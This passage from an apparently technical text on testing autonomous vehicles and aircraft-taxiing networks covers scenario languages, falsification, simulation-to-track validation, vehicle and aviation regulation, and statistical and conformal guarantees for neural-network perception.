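Someone still has to describe the scenarios. A list of ranges is enough for speed and distance, but it is awkward for a street scene because many combinations of values make no sense, such as two cars in the same space or heavy rain with a clear sky.

Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A Scenic program gives each feature a probability distribution and states the conditions that a scene must meet. To generate a scene, Scenic draws random values, and if they break a condition, it discards them and draws again. For example, a program for testing an aircraft on a runway contains the line

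`ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ rd`

"Ego" is the vehicle under test. The line places it up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and at a distance rd along the runway, where rd has its own distribution. A programmer can read and criticise these assumptions much more easily than a folder of ten thousand images.

VerifAI is a toolkit that connects these descriptions to a simulator. Dreossi, Fremont, Ghosh and their co-authors described it in a 2019 paper of the same name. It has four parts: a description of the scenarios, a choice of search methods, a monitor that scores each run, and a table of the failures. The user can write the requirement in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, or as ordinary code.

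Some of VerifAI's search methods don't use earlier results. One uses Halton sequences, which spread points more evenly than random sampling. For a single parameter between 0 and 1, the sequence could begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Other methods, including Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy sampling, use earlier results to choose new scenarios. Cross-entropy sampling starts with a broad distribution of scenarios, finds the runs with the lowest values, and shifts the distribution towards them. It therefore returns both individual counterexamples and a distribution that describes where failures are common.

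In one of the toolkit's first case studies, a car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when this fell below 15 metres. VerifAI found a scene in which the broken-down car was orange. The network detected it instead of the cones, so the car began the lane change too early, completed only part of it and crashed. Someone writing tests by hand could easily overlook this realistic failure.

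### Falsify, diagnose, retrain

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used Scenic and VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline using a camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller steers. Boeing didn't initially tell the Berkeley team which images it had used to train the network, so the team couldn't target known gaps in the training data.

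Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the test runs started further away, so Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get there:

within 10 seconds, eventually (always (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5)).

The robustness value is 1.5 minus the largest distance from the centreline in the last 20 seconds of the 30-second run. The "always" period can begin at any time in the first ten seconds, and the latest start gives the highest value because it leaves the least time for a violation.

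The Scenic program varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Fremont and colleagues ran about 4,000 random scenarios in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%, so random sampling was enough to find failures without an optimiser.

To find the causes, they plotted the robustness value against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

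Its behaviour on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the images were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they ran the same scenarios with shadows switched off, the irregular results disappeared. They also reran the counterexamples with the true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller did not cause the violations.

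They then trained new networks on images from the simulator, keeping the number of images the same:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes from the same program, spread evenly with a Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

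Retraining removed the problems with clouds and time of day. The extra scenes near the crossing helped there, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The network also did worse on the rest of the runway than the networks trained on more varied scenes.

Adding failures to the training set sometimes made the network worse. Fremont and colleagues took the network that had met the requirement in 82% of runs, added 20% more images and trained it further. The figure rose to 85% when the added images showed ordinary scenes, stayed at 82% when they showed scenes that cross-entropy sampling had chosen because they often caused failures, and fell to 73% when they showed only the crossing. Counterexamples therefore do not always make a good training set, and a developer has to test the whole system again after training on them.

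Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues say is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They used the same Scenic program to generate the main training images and to test the new networks. The improvement therefore applies to the conditions in that program and may be smaller in others.

### Generating traffic situations with a model checker

A Scenic program varies the details of a scenario that someone has thought of. VIVAS, a framework from researchers at Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, Italy, uses a model checker to generate the scenarios themselves. It began as a project for space systems, and *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, December 2024) applies it to driving.

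They model a motorway mathematically as three lanes and three cars, with each step lasting one second. The car under test stays in the middle lane, surrounded by a grid of nine cells. A traffic situation specifies which cells the other two cars occupy at one moment and which they occupy later. The researchers then use a model checker to try to prove that the situation can never happen. If it can happen, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of accelerations and lane changes that produces the situation.

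The grid allows 4,096 combinations, from which Goyal and colleagues selected 144. They ran each one in the CARLA driving simulator with four kinds of weather and three sets of starting positions. This gave 1,728 runs for each of four driving programs, all highly ranked in a public CARLA competition:

| Driving program | Crashes into a car ahead | Runs that didn't reach the goal | Runs that followed the planned situation | Situations covered, out of 144 |
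|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 90 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 228 | 230 | 610 | 86 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 35 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 64 |

TCP had by far the fewest crashes, largely because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane. Goyal and colleagues noticed this because they had also required the car to reach its goal. A falsifier that searched only for collisions would have made TCP seem the best of the four.

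The simulation often failed to reproduce the planned situation, even with Interfuser, which did so in 47% of runs. The mathematical model limits acceleration to 5.6 m/s² and braking to 4.6 m/s², but cars in the simulator reached 12 and 15 m/s². The driving programs also varied their speed, so the other cars didn't always end up in the intended cells. VIVAS checks each run and counts a situation as covered only if it occurred. Crashes in the other runs are still real crashes in the simulator, but they don't count towards coverage.

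This method spreads the runs over different situations, without using robustness values or trying to make each run worse than the last. An optimiser is used to find the worst version of a single situation. Engineers could combine the two by using the model checker to supply the situations and an optimiser to adjust the speeds and distances in each.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation does not prove that the system meets the requirement. For the experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the researchers chose requirements that simulated annealing could violate in 55% to 90% of 1,000 trials. The search therefore missed existing violations in 10% to 45% of trials, and someone who had run it only once might have concluded that the system was safe. The researchers took 300 steps without improvement as a sign that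 the search had reached a local minimum, where every small change raises the robustness value. Such a point could be close to a violation or far from one.

The ARCH-COMP results are similar. FReaK found violations of all four requirements for which the language model found none, so an engineer using only the language model would have seen no sign that the system violated them.

Repeating the search helps if each attempt has a reasonably high chance of success. If a search finds an existing violation 70% of the time, five independent attempts would all miss it only about once in 400 times. But the 70% rate is known only for benchmarks where other searches have found violations. The rate on a new system is unknown, and could be 70% or one in a million.

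Random sampling has the advantage that it can bound the failure rate. If 1,500 independent random runs all satisfy the requirement, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence, for scenarios drawn from the same distribution. As with adversarial attacks, the rule doesn't apply to runs that an optimiser selected to cause a failure. The optimiser's search for a violation may well have been more thorough, but there is no general way to derive a failure rate from it.

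A reproducible violation is much stronger evidence than a failure to find one. The *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* describes the competition's first independent check of entrants' claimed counterexamples, which uncovered several issues.

Every result also depends on the scenarios the engineers allowed. Fremont and colleagues found the problem at the runway crossing because their Scenic program placed the aircraft up to 2,000 metres along the runway. If the program had covered only the first 1,000 metres, no optimiser could have found the problem. They also removed tyre marks from the program because these hardly affected the original network. This simplified the search, but the results for the retrained networks don't cover runways with tyre marks.

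The simulator also limits which failures a search can find. In the version of CARLA that Goyal and colleagues used, rain changed the camera images but not the tyres' grip. Their tests could therefore find cases where the car fails to detect another vehicle in the rain, but not cases where it detects the vehicle, brakes and skids into it.

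## Whether simulation results hold in the world, and who accepts them as evidence

When a falsifier finds a violation, it shows that a simulated car can hit a simulated person. The real car might have stopped in time, which would make the violation a false alarm and create some extra work for engineers. A missed failure occurs when the simulated car stops in time but the real one would not. Missed failures are more dangerous because the simulation results give engineers no reason to look for them.

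### How a simulator can be wrong

Small errors in a simulation can turn a pass into a violation in the real world. In one of the earlier braking runs, a car travelling at 20 m/s detects the man at 31 metres and stops 6 metres from him, which satisfies the 5-metre rule. If the real tyres allow braking at only 7 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs 28.6 metres to stop and ends up 2.4 metres from him. If the tyres match the simulation but the real computer takes a tenth of a second longer to react, the car travels another 2 metres and stops 4 metres from him.

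Errors in the simulated images are harder to calculate. A network can respond to details that people don't notice, so a simulated pedestrian may be easier or harder for it to detect than a real one. Other road users may also behave unrealistically, since simulated drivers usually follow a script or a few simple rules and may brake where a real driver would accelerate.

Some simulations also give different results each time they run the same scenario. The driving software often consists of many programs that exchange messages, and small differences in timing can change what the car does. If a scenario ends in a collision half the time, a falsifier that runs it once has an even chance of missing the collision.

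A guided search makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a bug in the simulator makes a dark coat vanish whenever the sun is 7 degrees above the horizon. The optimiser looks for low robustness values, so it may well end up at 7 degrees. It is less likely to reach simulator errors that hide real failures, because an error that makes the car seem safer raises the robustness value and steers the search elsewhere.

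### A simulated pedestrian and a real car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated failures carry over to a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The team came from two University of California campuses, the motoring organisation AAA and the electronics company LG.

They first built a digital twin of part of the site. They drove around the area recording camera images and lidar data (distances measured by laser), turned the data into a three-dimensional model of the streets, and added surface textures made from tens of thousands of images. Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, drove both the simulated car and the real one, a 2018 Lincoln.

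In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second, hesitates partway and then continues. A program in the scenario language Scenic varied three numbers: how long after the car set off the pedestrian started walking (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they stood still. The requirement was

always (distance > 2.5),

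where the distance is in metres from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its sides are 0.95 metres from it.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to run on the track: two unsafe ones, three marginal ones that passed but lay close to failures, and two safe ones surrounded by other safe cases. They left out a group of unsafe cases in which the pedestrian starts late, because these were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

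On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform couldn't start itself at the right moment, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the platform by hand. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on about 25 runs. The 23 runs in the results were:

| Test case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Track runs that violated the requirement |
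|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The real car violated the requirement in 5 of the 8 runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) and satisfied it in 14 of the 15 runs of the other cases (93.3%). In one run, the car hit the dummy after braking at first and then inching forward while the dummy hesitated.

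Each unsafe case produced violations in at least half of its runs, so neither was really a false alarm. The violation in the third marginal case was a missed failure. In simulation, the car stayed further from the pedestrian in that case than in the first safe case, so the robustness value alone did not indicate the risk. The failures in nearby cases were a better indicator.

The robustness value was also a poor measure of severity. In the collision, the centres of the car and the dummy were 2.06 metres apart. But in a run of the second unsafe case, they came within 1.58 metres without colliding, presumably because the dummy was beside the car rather than in front of it.

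### What the track results are worth

The simulation results were clearly informative about the track results. If the two were unrelated, and all 23 runs were independent, a split at least this favourable to the simulation would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the runs repeat only seven cases. For the same reason, 62.5% is a rough figure. Even eight independent runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 91%.

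The 93.3% figure is little help in estimating how many failures the simulation would miss overall. Out of 1,000 random scenarios, the simulator would flag about 20, and if 62.5% of those also failed on the track, that would be 12 or 13 real failures. The other 980 would pass in simulation, but if 1.3% of them failed on the track, the simulation would have missed as many failures as it found. The two safe cases passed all five of their runs, but five clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 40%. Measuring the rate of missed failures would take hundreds of track runs on scenarios that looked safe. Since 25 runs take eight people a day, few teams would choose to do this.

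Some of the differences came from the experiment itself. The person with the countdown timer could be early or late, and satellite positioning errors could change where the car started. Others came from the simulator, whose lidar produced fewer points than the real one. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory.

To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timing from the track. Apollo would not drive from the real car's exact starting position, so they had to move the simulated car slightly. It then turned more sharply than the real car, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

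The differences between paths were measured with the Skorokhod metric, which records the worst deviation between two paths in position or time. The value is 1 if two paths are identical except for a 1-metre gap at one point or a 1-second delay throughout. Between the track and the simulations, the average value for each run was between 5 and 11. Between repeated simulations of the same case, it was between 1.1 and 3.7. The simulator itself is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

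If the real car's path stayed close enough to the simulated one, engineers could carry a guarantee over from simulation to reality. For example, if the simulated car always stays 6 metres away and the real car's path never differs from the simulated path by more than 2 metres, the real car stays at least 4 metres away, ignoring differences in timing. With a deviation of 5 metres, the guaranteed distance is less than 1 metre even in the second safe case, where the simulated car stayed 5.95 metres away. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to produce similar runs but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

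The researchers also replayed the six violations to look for causes. They attributed the collision to perception because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Testing the detector on its own would therefore have revealed at most one of the six problems. The experiment used a version of Apollo from January 2019, the latest that the car's hardware supported, so the results don't show how current driving software behaves.

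### Other simulators and smaller cars

An engineer without a test track can at least try a second simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched for failures of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. They found dangerous scenarios in both, but the same scenario could produce different safety violations and different movements of the car and pedestrian in each simulator. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator.

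If two simulators disagree about a scenario, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since both may simplify tyres or rain in the same way.

*Mind the Gap!* compared tests on a small physical car with tests on its digital twin. Some results carried over and others did not, even though the twin was a faithful copy. Small cars make physical tests affordable, but the results don't necessarily hold for a two-tonne vehicle at 20 metres per second, because the physics is very different.

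### Simulators learned from recorded driving

The GoMentum team had to survey the site and mark the lanes, crossings and signs in the model. A learned simulator replaces much of this work with a neural network trained on recordings of ordinary driving.

One approach fits a three-dimensional model to a single recorded drive. A program can then compute what the cameras would have recorded if the car had been half a metre further to the left. This allows closed-loop testing, in which the car's steering determines the next camera images. The images are less reliable further from the original path, where the program has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van. This is a problem for safety tests because a car that is about to crash has often left the path a competent driver would take.

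Another approach is to train a generative model, often called a world model, on many drives and use it to produce new scenes. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve described in 2025, generates matching video for several cameras and lets the user control conditions such as the weather and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model that produces lidar data as well as images.

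Engineers can check a simulation by running the network on a real image and on a simulated version of the same scene, then comparing its outputs. This is a better check than whether the simulated image looks realistic to people, which is not enough. If the network detects a man 31 metres away in both images, the simulation is accurate enough in that respect. But this check requires a real recording of the scene, and engineers rarely have recordings of the collisions they most want to simulate.

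A learned simulator can also have the same blind spots as the network it tests. Suppose a company trains both on its own driving recordings, which contain almost no wheelchair users. The network may not learn to detect them, and the simulator will rarely generate one. The same gap in the data would then make the car unsafe and let it pass the tests.

### What road regulators accept

In the European Union, manufacturers need type approval for a new kind of vehicle, which means an authority checks it against common technical rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driving systems that work without a driver. It covers vehicles that operate in a defined area, travel a fixed route between two points, or park themselves in designated car parks.

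The regulation relies heavily on scenarios and defines three kinds. Nominal scenarios are ordinary, foreseeable traffic situations. Critical scenarios include very unlikely events and difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or low sunlight shining into a camera. Failure scenarios involve a broken part. Falsification is a natural way to look for critical scenarios, but manufacturers can choose their own methods and must describe them in their application.

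For approval, manufacturers need not only tests but also documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Neither falsification nor a practical amount of test driving can establish that a system meets this standard. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use.

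Authorities can accept simulation results if the manufacturer shows that the simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the system and conditions being tested. The GoMentum experiment is a good example of evidence about accuracy. Judging such evidence is hard, because an authority would have to decide whether a simulator that reproduced 5 of 8 unsafe runs is credible, and for what purpose.

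The EU rules are in force, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them on 3 March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March and removed the limit on the number of vehicles with automated valet parking that authorities can approve.

The United Nations has agreed on wider rules, but they were not yet binding in October 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted them in June, in two votes because two separate treaties apply. Countries in the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

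Under the 1958 treaty, a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the rules take effect at the end of January 2027 as UN Regulation No. 185. Under the 1998 treaty, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each country is expected to start adopting some or all of the rules into its own law. A country that can't do so must explain why in writing.

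GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as sources of test evidence under the new rules. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after release and write a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft had no single performance score that a vehicle must reach. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) record that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

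This allows manufacturers to use semi-formal methods. A manufacturer could include a Scenic program in its safety case, along with the requirement in signal temporal logic, the search budget and a comparison with track tests. The authority could then see exactly which conditions the search covered. But a manufacturer could also submit results from a million simulated miles with a written description of the scenarios, and the outcome would depend heavily on how demanding the assessor is.

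Regulators are still working out how to judge simulators. A June 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation tool and identify its limitations. Guidance on interpreting the new rules was also still a draft in the spring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a revised version was expected to reach the responsible working party in September.

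A separate effort aims to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a May workshop where uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility were among the unresolved issues. The GoMentum results raise the same issues. If simulated and real paths can differ by 5 metres, a sensible rule would require a larger safety margin in simulation, but the size of that margin still has to be decided.

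### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has accepted formal proof as evidence for longer than the car industry has. A 2011 supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lets engineers replace some tests with formal analysis. But the standard also calls for tracing every part of a program to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network.

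Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, examined the problem with experts from companies including Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. They considered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, but still identified seven main challenges: verifiability, specifiability (writing down what the network should do), probabilistic assessment, resilience, data quality, explainability and robustness. Formal proof could help with robustness and verifiability, but it cannot show that the training data represent the conditions in which an aircraft will fly.

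The international aviation standard that should deal with these problems is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on it since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are due in June 2027.

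The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. The paper isn't binding, so a company that wants to certify a network has to agree with the agency on what evidence will be enough. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a 2023 report by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, presents formal methods as one possible way to meet some of the agency's objectives for trained networks, alongside testing and checks on data. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first set of proposed rules for trustworthy AI.

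### Whether interest is growing

Researchers often say that interest in semi-formal methods is growing. The claim is plausible, but the available counts measure something slightly different. Newcomb (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed work from January 2020 to June 2025. The search returned 916 papers, of which 46 qualified:

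| Year | Studies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 16 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 (first half) | 8 |

The average number of studies rose from about 6 a year in 2020–2022 to about 12 a year afterwards. But the number fell by more than two-thirds between 2023 and 2024, and Newcomb describes output as steady over the period. The proceedings *Bridging the Gap between AI and Reality* contributed more of the conference papers than any other. That conference first took place in 2023, and because the numbers are so small, it may account for part of the peak.

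The review probably also misses much of the semi-formal work. Its search terms included "model checking" and "runtime verification" but not "falsification" or "simulation", and it excluded studies of autonomous systems in general. Many of the 46 studies are about proving properties of networks. Machine-learning research grew quickly in these years, so a constant number of papers would be a shrinking share of the field.

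More recent evidence from verification competitions is mixed. VNN-COMP attracted more teams in 2026 than in 2025. This suggests growing interest in proofs about networks, although coding agents have also made verifiers easier to build. The ARCH-COMP category for closed-loop systems added no new benchmarks.

Some industrial use is well documented. Boeing supplied the taxiing network that researchers tested with Scenic and VerifAI, and LG took part in the GoMentum experiment. Newcomb's review includes a 2023 study by Kirov and other engineers at Collins Aerospace that combines proof and search. Their verifier first tries to prove a requirement for all permitted inputs. If the result is "unknown", a randomised simulation searches for an input that violates the requirement. These are research projects and don't show that manufacturers routinely use such methods to decide whether a product is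 ready for release, though companies may use them more than their publications show.

Formal descriptions of scenarios are more widely used than formal requirements. By 2020, the standards body ASAM had published OpenSCENARIO, a file format for describing traffic in simulators, and the company Foretellix had released its own scenario language. Engineers can use either without writing a formal requirement or running a falsifier, so their popularity is only indirect evidence of interest in semi-formal methods.

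Acceptance of simulation has grown most clearly among regulators. The EU regulation has allowed simulation evidence since 2022, a United Nations regulation on driver assistance has an annex on the credibility of simulation tools, and the rules adopted in June 2026 include simulation for fully automated vehicles. This gives manufacturers a reason to make their simulations more rigorous, and semi-formal methods are one way to do so. However, Newcomb still lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps. Few experiments have tested how well simulated failures predict real ones as directly as the 23 runs at GoMentum.

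## Probabilistic guarantees and runtime monitors

A falsifier that finds no violation doesn't give engineers a failure rate, and a proof about a whole car with a camera is usually infeasible. For a guarantee between these two, engineers can simulate randomly drawn runs and use statistics to put an upper bound on the failure rate. They can also add a simpler, verified controller that takes over when a violation is near.

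### Estimating how often a requirement fails

Statistical model checking estimates the probability p that a run violates a formal requirement. Engineers define a probability distribution over scenarios, for example in a Scenic program, and draw n independent runs from it. A program checks each run against the requirement, such as the STL formula always (gap > 5). The share of runs that violate it, p̂, is the estimate of p.

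Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off this estimate is likely to be:

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ ε is at most 2·e^(−2nε²).

Engineers who accept a probability δ of a larger error can set the right-hand side to δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Keeping the error below one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires ln 40/0.0002, or about 18,450, runs. At half an hour per run, that is just over a year on one computer or four days on a hundred.

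The required number of runs, n, doesn't depend on the size of the network, which is the main advantage over verification. The main disadvantage is that n grows with 1/ε², so keeping the error ε below 1 in 10,000 takes 184 million runs.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare, because it has to hold for every possible p. If 184 of the 18,450 runs violate the requirement, the inequality only puts the failure rate between 0 and 2%, while an exact calculation gives about 0.9% to 1.2%. If no run fails, the zero-failure bound puts the rate below 1% after only 300 runs.

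Engineers don't have to fix n in advance. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons, who introduced statistical model checking in 2002, used a sequential test, in which engineers check after every run whether they have enough evidence to stop. Suppose they want to know whether the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000 or at least 1 in 100, and accept a 5% risk of wrongly choosing either one. They can stop and choose the lower rate after 326 runs without a violation, or the higher rate if two of the first 180 runs have violations.

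Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM calculate the probability instead of estimating it from samples. But they need an explicit probabilistic model with few variables (*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, 2025), and no such model exists for a camera.

### Simulating rare conditions more often

Suppose the sun is very low in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios, and the car violates the requirement only in 10% of these. The true violation rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no violation.

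In importance sampling, engineers make the rare condition common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. If half of the 1,000 runs have a low sun, about 50 of them will violate the requirement. Each run then counts with a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. For a run with a low sun,

weight = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

The estimated violation rate is

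(50 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.0001,

which is the correct 1 in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 runs to be as accurate.

The accuracy of the weights depends on how well the engineers know how often the sun is low. If the real frequency is 1 in 500, the true violation rate is twice the estimate.

Failures that nobody anticipated are a bigger problem. Suppose the car also fails in 1 in 10,000 of the other scenarios, which doubles the true rate. There is about a 95% chance that none of the 500 runs without a low sun would fail, and the estimate would then be half the true rate. If one did fail, its weight of about 2 would make the estimate roughly ten times too high.

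Importance sampling also lets engineers use a falsifier's results to estimate the probability of failure. For example, they can draw new runs from the distribution that VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler produces and weight them, as long as that distribution still includes every scenario that could fail.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors in past runs to bound the error in the next one. Suppose engineers simulate 99 runs and record the largest error in the network's distance estimate during each. If the 95th smallest of these 99 errors is 3 metres, the largest error in a new run will be at most 3 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

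The argument is short. If all 100 runs come independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, with n calibration runs and an accepted failure probability α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If k is greater than n, there are too few runs to set a limit. For example, 99 runs can support a claim of 99% but not 99.5%.

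The method works for any network and any distribution, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same runs is equally likely. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) meets this requirement by giving each closed-loop run a random starting state and its own random disturbances. It then uses conformal prediction to check, at a chosen confidence level, whether such runs reach their goal and avoid unsafe states.

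The 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. An unlucky set of 99 runs could produce a limit that covers only 90% of future runs. Some tools therefore report both the coverage and the confidence that the calibration set achieves it.

### Conformal prediction in a network verifier

NNV, a verifier developed mainly at Vanderbilt University, can use conformal prediction on networks that are too large for a proof. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tests this on TinyYOLO, an object-detection network. The tool first searches at random for a counterexample. It then trains a simpler network to imitate the original, measures the difference between the two on random inputs, and uses conformal prediction to set a margin for that difference. Finally, it enlarges the simpler network's reachable set by the margin and uses the result in place of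 the original's reachable set.

Tumlin and colleagues chose three of the benchmark's 72 specifications at random, each allowing pixel changes of one brightness level. The tool reported that all three held, taking 111 to 132 seconds each. With at least 99.9% confidence, the enlarged set contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution.

Each specification used 9,230 calibration samples. The reasoning behind this number is similar to that for the zero-failure bound. If the largest of m differences sets the margin, the margin covers less than 99.9% of inputs only when all m samples fall within the 99.9% of inputs with the smallest differences. The probability of that is 0.999^m, which drops to 0.1% at m = 6,905. If the second-largest difference sets the margin, reaching the same probability requires 9,230 samples.

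The time required depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, and unstable neurons don't add to it. But the result is much weaker than a proof of local robustness, because an attacker could still find a harmful change even if 99.9% of random changes are harmless.

Tumlin and colleagues state that the set may leave out some outputs, but the tool still reports "UNSAT", the same word it uses after a sound proof. NNV's entry in VNN-COMP 2025 also included a conformal method, and Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the developers' statement that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition scores probabilistic and sound answers the same way, so readers can't tell from the results which kind earned the points.

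### From single errors to whole runs

Neighbouring images within one run are very similar, so their errors are not exchangeable. A thousand images from one drive therefore can't serve as a thousand calibration runs.

One solution is to calibrate each time step separately, using many independent runs, and to raise the confidence required at each step so that the guarantee covers the whole run. For a run of T steps, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification* gives the required confidence per step as 1 − α/T, where α is the error probability allowed over the whole run. A 30-second run with a control step every 0.1 seconds has 300 steps, so 95% confidence over the whole run requires 1 − 0.05/300, or about 99.98%, at each step. That takes at least 5,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for a single step.

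Cleaveland and colleagues developed a less conservative method, which *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adopts. The method gives each run a single score, the largest weighted error at any step, and calibrates on these scores. An optimiser chooses the weights so that steps with typically larger errors don't loosen the limits on the others.

Engineers can then pass the limits to a closed-loop verifier. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification* limits the perception network's errors, and the verifier computes the reachable set for all errors within those limits. This avoids describing every image a camera could produce. *Conformal Reachability* applies the same idea when the physics is unknown. It learns a model of how the system moves and sets limits on the model's errors. Both results are probabilistic, even though the reachability calculation may be exact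 about everything else.

### When it starts to rain

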